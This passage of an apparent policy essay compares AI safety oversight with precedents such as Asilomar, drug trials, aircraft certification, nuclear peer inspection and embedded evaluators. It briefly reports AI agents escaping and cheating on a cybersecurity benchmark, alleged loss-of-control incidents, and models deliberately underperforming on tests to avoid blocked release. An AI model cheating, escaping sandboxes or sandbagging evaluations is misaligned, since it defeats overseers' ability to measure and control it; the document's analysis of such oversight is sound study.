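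Researchers kept competing under the rules and sometimes found ways around them. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard took its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down in England. Genentech and its partners assembled an insulin gene chemically, which the rules treated more leniently than DNA from human cells, and were the first to make human insulin in bacteria. Commercial rivals could therefore work under containment levels. But the full halt came before those rivals had investors, and Berg doubted that scientists could repeat it in a commercial field. He wrote in Nature in 2008 that it is too late once company scientists dominate a field.

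AI companies already have customers for the models they would hold back, so a general pause would be much more costly than the 1974 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments. This objection is weaker against a halt on something the companies don't yet sell, such as letting an AI system design and train its successor without human review.

#### Public funding

NIH could enforce its guidelines because university biologists depended on its grants. The original version was binding only on research that NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) notes. Other federal agencies adopted the rules, but Congress never passed the bills that would have extended them to industry. Many companies submitted their plans to NIH anyway, partly to reassure the public and partly to avoid legislation.

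No agency has the leverage over frontier AI that grants provided over the biologists, because the companies raise their own money. AI differs most from the precedent in this respect. A government could use its purchases or its control over chip exports, but it would have to design these as safety measures. The lack of funding leverage matters less for the initial agreement, which was voluntary, than for what followed, because without the grants the biologists would have had no easy way to enforce their containment levels. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels used for dangerous microbes, but it enforces them itself.

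#### Experts who can bound the hazard

When biologists halted experiments in 1974, they did not know how likely their organisms were to survive, spread or cause disease. The Asilomar statement gives this ignorance as the reason for caution. The biologists became able to limit the risk later, through weakened strains and experiments in animals.

AI developers are in a similar position to the biologists in 1974, so their uncertainty isn't a reason to reject the precedent. They might learn less from a pause than the biologists did, however. The biologists worked with K-12, which was the same feeble bacterium every year, so a result from 1977 still applied in 1980. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and researchers have no agreed way to weaken a model and prove that it will stay weak. An AI moratorium modelled on Asilomar should therefore come with a list of experiments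 to run during it, and its planners should not assume that reassuring results from one generation of models will apply to the next.

Josh Thorsteinson, commenting on an effective altruism forum, thinks a voluntary AI moratorium may be worth trying but doubts it would work. He points out that the biologists' pause before the Asilomar conference lasted only seven months. The pause also did not apply to most of their field. The closest AI equivalent would be a short halt to a few named kinds of experiment, with a date set for a meeting at which developers had to produce safeguards. People often cite Asilomar to support a general slowdown, which would go much further.

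### What Asilomar left out

Some scholars think that copying Asilomar would be a mistake even if it succeeded. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard, J. Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University and Krishanu Saha argue that the scientists at Asilomar defined the problem as one that scientists could solve. The scientists asked how to stop organisms escaping from laboratories, and paid little attention to what people would do with the technology, who would own it, or whether the public wanted it. Their focus on containment was therefore of little help in the disputes that followed when companies deliberately released genetically modified crops. Hurlbut also criticises the lesson usually drawn from Asilomar, that scientists see the future first and the law has to catch up. He thinks this gives experts the power to decide which questions count.

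The organisers' account supports part of this. They limited attendance, did not seek official government representatives, and kept the session tapes from general circulation. One of the five subject areas concerned ethics and law, but the organisers set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly building a programme to use the same techniques in weapons. Even a conference that discussed weapons might not have discovered or stopped that programme, but laboratory safety rules could not restrain a government that meant to cause harm.

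The participants' motives were also mixed, and the Harvard International Review article quotes some who feared "heavy legislation" if they failed to agree. Wanting to avoid outside control doesn't make a safety rule bad, and the 1976 guidelines were strict enough to annoy many of the people who had asked for them. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium a mistake. But people who write rules partly to keep others from doing so have a reason to avoid questions they find uncomfortable.

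Defenders of the conference reply that participants could not have agreed on everything in four days. Berg said the organisers deliberately limited the agenda to safety because it was the urgent question and the one they were competent to answer. Judging public involvement by the conference alone is also unfair. NIH consulted advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment before it issued the guidelines, and the Cambridge board gave residents a real decision. Yet the advisers and the board became involved after scientists had framed the issue as containment, and Sullivan's instructions limited the board to the same question.

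In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. The agenda was wider this time, covering biological weapons, AI, artificial cells and organisms designed for release, and the organisers invited social scientists, ethicists and younger researchers as well as biologists. Afterwards participants drafted and endorsed 27 "entreaties", or appeals, on the governance of biotechnology. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* announced them. The meeting answered the complaint about narrow subjects better than the complaint about power, because the organisers still chose the guests.

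The wider meeting also produced nothing like the table of containment levels. In 1975, a group whose members had similar training voted on one question, and a funder turned the group's answer into rules within sixteen months. The wider meeting's entreaties cover far more of what Jasanoff and Hurlbut wanted discussed, but no agency has to act on them.

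## Outside approval and peer inspection

The scientists who drafted the Asilomar rules wanted to do the experiments that the rules governed. American drug companies, by contrast, must give a government agency the chance to refuse before they first test a new drug on people, and again before they sell it. Oil companies in the British North Sea must convince a regulator with a written safety argument, and American nuclear operators inspect one another.

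### Drug trials in phases

Before 1962, an American company could start selling a new drug 60 days after sending the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that it was safe, unless the agency objected. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data were poor and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. She was still asking in November 1961, when German doctors linked the drug to babies born with severely shortened limbs. Thalidomide harmed around 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA knew of only 17 in the United States, although the law barely controlled drug research and Merrell had already given doctors more than two million tablets for what it called research.

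The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962 reversed the default. A company now needed the FDA's positive approval, and had to prove in well-controlled studies that the drug worked as well as that it was safe. The law also gave the FDA more control over research on people, and the agency's regulations of 1963 divided it into three phases. The FDA gives these rough figures for modern trials:

| Phase | Participants | Main question | Drugs that go on |
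|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? | About 70 per cent |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | About 33 per cent |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 25 to 30 per cent |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives an overall success rate of 6 or 7 per cent. Companies themselves abandon many of the rest, because the drugs don't work or won't make money.

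The phases protect people even when nobody knows what might go wrong, because a company gives the drug to a large group only after the results in a small one are acceptable. But a small group is unlikely to reveal a rare harm. If a drug kills a fraction p of the people who take it, the chance that n people all survive is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So if all 60 people in a trial survive, researchers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a risk of death above 1 in 20. If all 3,000 people in a larger trial survive, they can rule out a risk above 1 in 1,000. A drug that killed one user in 10,000 would probably pass all three phases and then kill about 100 of its first million users, so regulators keep collecting reports of harm after approval.

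Requiring approval can also do harm. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans, and that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Other economists thought he blamed the law for too much of the fall, since fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too.

### TGN1412

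On 13 March 2006, staff at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, gave six healthy men the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. Two more men received a placebo. The dose was one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated, and the British drug regulator had approved the trial.

The staff injected the men about ten minutes apart. The first symptoms came roughly an hour after each injection, so nearly all the men had received the drug before anyone could see that it was dangerous. All six had a severe immune reaction and multiple organ failure. They survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

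The trial started with a small group, as is usual, but gave the drug to all six men without waiting to see how the first reacted. If the staff had waited a day after the first man, they would probably have harmed only him. An expert group under Gordon Duff recommended that trials of high-risk new drugs treat one person first and wait long enough for the expected reactions to appear before treating the next. It also criticised the choice of dose. Monkeys were a poor guide because the drug affected their immune cells differently, and a calculation based on the drug's target in human cells suggested that the "small" dose would occupy about 90 per cent of those targets.

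An AI company that first releases a model to a thousand trusted users learns from that step only if it waits long enough for harm to appear before releasing the model to the public. Someone using the model to plan an attack may need months. If all thousand users get access at the same time, even a fault that shows within minutes could still reach all of them.

### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

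An aircraft maker needs a type certificate, an approval of the design, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or its equivalent abroad. The maker and the FAA agree on which rules apply and how the maker will show that it meets them, through analysis, ground tests and flight tests. Engineers sort the failures they can think of by effect. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which in practice means about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it.

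The FAA has never had enough specialists to check everything, so it authorises some of the aircraft manufacturers' employees to make findings on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed these employees itself.

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. The original version could move that part by 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speed. A reading from one sensor could activate MCAS. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds. Faulty readings set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March,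 and the two crashes killed 346 people.

An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to judge it, partly because information about the changes was scattered across many documents. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to know had agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual without knowing that Boeing had made it more powerful. A congressional committee also cited a 2016 survey in which 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA perceived undue pressure inside the company.

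An outside check is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the maker's own. Suppose the maker misses 10 per cent of dangerous faults and an independent reviewer misses 10 per cent of whatever is left, so that together they miss 1 per cent. Now suppose the reviewer works from the maker's description, and half of the faults the maker missed can't be seen in it. The reviewer misses all of that half and a tenth of the rest, so 5.5 per cent of all dangerous faults get through.

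Delegation was already in use during the nine years before the Lion Air crash, when accidents on American airlines' scheduled flights killed only one passenger. The crashes therefore don't prove that all delegation is reckless. The problem was that the FAA didn't know which changes mattered. In 2020 Congress required makers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA a say over which of their employees act on its behalf. Having more than one regulator also helped after the second crash, since China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did.

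### Safety cases

Certification against detailed rules can lead a company to think only about the rules. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, came to that view after investigating the disaster of 6 July 1988 at Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, which killed 167 people. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump and loosely covered the opening. The evening shift didn't know this and started the pump, and the leaking gas exploded. The platform's firewalls could resist fire but not a blast. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before the disaster, but Cullen judged the inspection too superficial to be much use.

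Cullen recommended that every operator write a safety case, and British law required it from 1992. The operator must identify the hazards of its own platform and persuade the safety regulator that it controls them. It may not operate the platform until the regulator accepts the case. Operators of nuclear plants and large chemical works in Britain already did similar work.

A safety case has three parts: a claim, an argument and evidence. The claim might be that everyone aboard can survive a gas fire long enough to escape. The argument would be that sensors will detect the leak, valves will close, a wall will hold back the fire for an hour, and people can leave in forty minutes. The evidence would be test results for the sensors, valves and wall, and the times from evacuation drills. A reviewer can challenge any part. For example, if a blast would bring the wall down before the fire reached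 it, even excellent evidence of the wall's fire resistance wouldn't support the claim.

The method's weakness is that people can write a persuasive argument for something they already believe. On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a new safety case, compiled by its maker, BAE Systems, with the defence ministry and an independent adviser, QinetiQ.

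Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the loss, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer when it handed over the work. The compilers had rated the relevant fire hazard as improbable. Haddon-Cave thought that nearly everyone had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, so the work became documentation of that belief. He proposed shorter documents, written by people who knew the aircraft. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, goes further, arguing that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages them to overlook contrary evidence. She wants them to look for ways it could be unsafe.

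Both criticisms are reasons to value a hostile reader. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers made it weak evidence of overall risk. A safety-case regulator's staff do the same work when they reject a case, but METR's objection had no legal effect because no regulator had to accept the report before Anthropic could use or sell the model.

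### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Operators thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

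Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and its operators had misread their instruments in the same way. They recovered because the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors then wrote memos warning that operators needed new instructions, but nobody passed the warning on to Three Mile Island.

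The companies that ran America's reactors responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. They acted largely out of self-interest. Live Science reports that public support for nuclear power had fallen from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, and another bad accident at any plant could have closed them all. For that reason, the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

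INPO collects reports of faults and sends the lessons to all its members. About every two years, it also sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other companies to each plant. The team spends around two weeks watching operators, maintenance crews and managers at work, then gives the plant a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5. INPO shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers. The operators' jointly owned insurer uses the ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law also gives reactor owners a financial stake in each other's safety, because they may all have to contribute to the compensation after a serious accident.

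The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant, which gives weight to INPO's criticism. In March 1987 it shut Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. According to Rees, INPO had criticised the plant's managers for years without much result. After the shutdown, INPO's president took the matter to the board of the company that owned the plant, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. The company acted on the problem INPO had found only after the shutdown stopped the plant from earning money.

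#### The evidence

In 2010 INPO's president, James Ellis, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical American reactor in the early 1980s produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and shut down automatically seven times a year. By 2010, he said, a typical reactor produced 91 per cent and had no automatic shutdowns in a year.

The improvement was large, but there were no American plants outside INPO to compare with those inside it. Over the same years the NRC tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and many plants passed to companies that specialised in running them. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that plants sold in the electricity market reforms did not become less safe, and improved on some measures. Rees's interviews and the Peach Bottom case give good reason to think INPO contributed, but the size of its contribution is unknown.

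Peer inspection also missed problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten through about fifteen centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Neither INPO nor NRC inspectors had caught the damage. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut for inspection by the end of 2001, but had let the owner wait until February.

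Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid with INPO, but it also prevents the public from judging the institute's work. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had requested them. A similar body for AI could make companies safer without giving outsiders a reason to believe that they are safer.

### Two theories of accidents

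Inspection is worth much less if serious accidents are unavoidable. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that they are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can see at the time, and tight coupling means that a disturbance spreads too fast for people to intervene. Three Mile Island was his main example. He warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions, and he argued for abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

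A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, among them aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. According to their high reliability theory, these organisations have few accidents because crews train constantly, report their own mistakes without fear of punishment, check one another, and let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank.

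Scott Sagan compared the theories with the record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many close calls, though he had expected to find high reliability. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound the signal for war instead, and pilots ran to interceptors carrying nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

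Sagan's cases show how a safeguard can create a danger, as Perrow predicted. But none of the close calls ended in an accidental nuclear explosion, so a defender of high reliability theory can cite the same record. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because he can attribute a decade without accidents to luck. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, doubts that the theory fits even Three Mile Island, where managers could have prevented the accident by passing on the warning from Davis-Besse.

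The theories make different predictions about AI. A swarm of agents exchanging messages at machine speed is complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow's theory predicts that escapes will continue even at well-managed companies and that some will start in the safeguards. The Hugging Face attack fits this theory because it arose from a test that was part of how OpenAI measures danger. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. High reliability theory predicts that companies that report small failures and learn from them will have fewer large ones.

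Counting incidents could help decide between them, but only with a record of how much the agents were used. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI had 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That number would be alarming over ten thousand hours of agents' work, but it might be a good record over ten billion hours if all the incidents were minor.

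The practical advice also differs. Perrow's followers would loosen the coupling by letting fewer agents communicate with one another and enforcing delays between steps. The Berkeley group's followers would train staff and protect those who report mistakes. A company can do both, but the organisations the Berkeley group admired had years to practise with equipment that changed slowly, whereas AI developers replace theirs every few months.

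### Proposals to copy aviation and nuclear power

In September 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's. The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* collected reactions. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation, an American non-profit, wanted the AI industry to adopt aviation's rigorous testing before use and its accident investigations, which seek causes rather than blame. Dennis Yap, who runs an AI start-up, wanted the largest companies to bear the heaviest duties, as in the regulation of banks and large aircraft.

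Some scholars have proposed the nuclear industry's institute, INPO, as a model for AI. David Victor, a policy scholar at UC San Diego who sits on INPO's advisory board, proposed in the Los Angeles Times that the big American AI companies start a small consortium for peer review and expand it later. Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath argued for a similar system in Live Science. Rival companies would evaluate one another's models before release, and independent auditors would check that the companies comply.

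#### Hazards nobody has listed

Aviation's certification rules grew out of a century of crashes. Engineers know what an aircraft is for and can list most of the ways it can fail, yet regulators still certified the Boeing 737 MAX with MCAS, its flawed flight-control software. Nobody can list most of the ways a general-purpose AI model can fail. Alan Tan, who teaches aviation law in Singapore, sees a more basic obstacle. No one disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety, but there is little agreement on how much priority safety should have in AI.

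Drug trials may be the better precedent here, because they limit exposure to harms that nobody predicted. But like the biologists' tests on K-12, they depend on the tested item staying the same. If an AI company changes its model or connects it to new tools between stages, the earlier results only partly apply. INPO's method doesn't need a complete list of hazards either, because its inspectors look for careless work. An experienced engineer can recognise a team that ignores alarms without knowing what accident will follow.

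#### Rivals' secrets

In 1979 most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching each other to run reactors and couldn't take customers from a neighbour that had an accident. AI companies compete for the same customers, and one might gain from a rival's embarrassment as long as the public didn't turn against the whole industry. Victor expects few of them to lend key employees as inspectors or risk their intellectual property, but he thinks enough top engineers are worried about safety to staff an independent body.

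Competing airlines found they could share information about failures without sharing designs. In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend, and 92 people died. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. From 1976 NASA ran a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. Pilots trusted it because NASA had no power to punish them, and the FAA agreed to waive penalties for many honest mistakes reported promptly.

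AI companies could copy this more easily than full peer review. A report that agents had escaped through a weakness in a sandbox would help competitors protect themselves without revealing how to train a better model. Companies would find it harder to share a failure caused by their training methods, because they guard those methods from competitors.

#### The threat behind the peers

Victor told KPBS in *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that INPO's inspections began as an informal, non-binding arrangement, but the NRC could already close the companies involved. The chemical industry tried something closer to pure self-regulation. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, American manufacturers adopted a code called Responsible Care, at first without outside inspection or penalties. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members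 with similar companies and found no sign that the programme had made members improve faster. If anything, members reduced their toxic emissions more slowly, probably because careless companies could join for the reputation and then do little.

On AI, Victor concedes that companies regulate themselves partly because they fear something worse from the state, and that the American government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly. Bhardwaj thinks private coordination works only inside a system of public authority, and warns that it could otherwise become a cartel or a publicity exercise.

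AI companies face some threat of government action. California has sued OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry. But lawsuits and investigations usually come after the harm and take years, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut the Peach Bottom nuclear plant at once. An AI consortium founded now could send inspectors, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations does, but it would lack the backing of a regulator with the power to shut a member down, which made Peach Bottom's owner listen to the institute's inspectors.

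### Embedded evaluators

Amodei cited a different precedent for his embedded evaluators: the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. The evaluators' main job would be to verify that an AI company follows its own safety practices. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" what a company claims to do.

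#### What bank supervisors can do

American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks. The examiners read internal reports, question staff and can demand changes, and their agencies can fine a bank or restrict its business. Some evidence suggests that this helps. Beverly Hirtle and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that banks that received more attention from examiners because they were among the largest in their district made safer loans and did not grow more slowly.

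The failures of bank supervision are better known than its successes. One agency had about 65 examiners working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank's traders in London lost over $6 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings against it when it collapsed in 2023, about three times the number at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them.

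The bank model depends on legal power and the will to use it. The AI version has no such power, but evaluators are supposed to publish their findings, while bank examiners' findings are usually confidential. Because the evaluators' only sanction is that someone may read their report and act on it, control over publication matters more at an AI company than at a bank.

#### Anthropic's terms

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, though both had promised the opposite in September. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports.

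Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

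The six evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, although it will generally try to share details when there is a strong reason. It also reports that Anthropic admits its comparison with bank examiners is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. They can't read everything, but six people who choose what to read can still find things that a company would rather not publish.

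Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker positions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide reports that the first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and that Anthropic pays Accenture's fee and already runs a joint business group with it. An open letter by evaluators argued against such commercial ties. Accountancy has long had this problem, since an auditor who depends on a client for other work has a reason not to upset it.

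#### OpenAI's terms

Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz sets out the terms of these agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions |
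| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Examining the inside of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These are useful studies by capable organisations. Apollo will test whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, and OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Mowshowitz points out that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, that the company limits whom they can talk to, and that none of the four is checking whether it follows its own safety commitments. Amodei had proposed evaluators mainly for that last task.

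Under another limit, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule guards against misunderstandings, but if an engineer told Apollo that managers had skipped a test, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI also approves members of some of the teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but former employees make a similar complaint. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that he had watched outside auditors bargain over small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised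 employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why access matters. OpenAI first gave METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, two days on site. The researchers found gaps in the data and returned twice, for a total of six days. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Reuters reports that they stood by their findings, but that worry about discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. Bank examiners don't have this worry because banks can't refuse their visits.

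In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, notes that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei agrees that companies' promises are not enough and wants the law to require embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz supports that requirement but worries that the audits and tests in Amodei's plan lack "teeth".

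The NRC's resident inspectors would be a closer model than bank examiners for evaluators backed by enforcement power. They work at every American nuclear plant, and the NRC limits how long they stay at one site so that they don't grow too close to its staff. Their inspection reports are generally public, and the plant's owner can't redact them or end an inspection. The NRC can also order a reactor to shut down. The inspectors can still miss serious problems, as they did with the hole at Davis-Besse.

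## How AI developers stage their own work

AI companies stage some of their work under rules they wrote themselves, and no resident inspector can order them to stop training. They began by deciding who could have a finished model, and later added rules about whether to continue training a model.

### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It first released a version with 124 million parameters, then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November.

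OpenAI used the months between releases to look for misuse, and outside researchers studied the larger versions. When a group at Cornell asked people how credible they found the models' text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million version 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger from more credible text. OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse.

The steps were limited and OpenAI measured something at each one, but it had not set out in advance what result would make it stop. It also could not have kept such a model out of circulation for long. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published a model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI could not reverse any of the steps either, because people kept the files they downloaded.

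### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 covered training as well as release. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-1 was for systems such as chess programs, ASL-2 for the chatbots of the time, and ASL-3 for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed some ability to act on their own. Anthropic left the definition of ASL-4 for later. It based the scheme on the biosafety levels used in biology laboratories, as Rodriguez (2026) notes on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

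A biologist usually knows which microbe she is ordering before she chooses a laboratory, but Anthropic finds out what a model can do by training it. Anthropic's policy therefore called for tests during training, at least once for every fourfold increase in effective computing power (raw computing power adjusted for better methods). Anthropic also pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, so the policy, as written, had all the parts of a staged process.

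In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out. It chose the more cautious option, as the physicists had when they assumed that every collision of nitrogen nuclei would cause a reaction.

### From a test result to a decision

A capability threshold works as a gate when it is linked to an evaluation, a required safeguard and a decision. The thresholds quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) include one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

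Nobody can ethically run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They might ask 100 novices to plan a difficult but harmless laboratory task, half with the model and half with only the internet. Suppose 25 of the 50 with the model succeed, and 10 of the 50 without it. The company must then judge whether that difference means the model would significantly help someone build a real weapon. If it does, the model needs stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft. The company also decides whether its safeguards are good enough to go ahead, and holds the model back if they aren't.

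OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for each type of danger. A model rated High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and must have adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical creates a new kind of threat, and must have safeguards during development. The distinction makes sense because a model that can break into computers by itself may do damage before it is released.

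The gate fails if the evaluation underestimates what the model can do. Testers may phrase a question badly or deny the model a tool that a criminal would give it. Rodriguez reports that researchers have also found models deliberately doing badly on tests when a good score would have prevented their release. Testers can sometimes detect this by training the model further on the task and seeing whether its score jumps.

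### What the frameworks require

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. METR counted how many contained each kind of commitment:

| Commitment | Frameworks, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Limit dangerous uses of a released model | 12 |
| Protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft | 11 |
| Set capability thresholds | 9 |
| Halt release if safeguards fall short | 9 |
| Halt development if safeguards fall short | 8 |
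| Design tests to draw out the model's full ability | 7 |

Commitments that would delay a company most are less common than those it can meet while continuing to work. METR counted Anthropic among the companies that would halt development, based on an older version of its policy. In the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing risk reports and a safety roadmap, but dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

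In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has promised to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Rodriguez sums up the clause as permission to cut corners when somebody else does. The conditions are stricter than that, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them.

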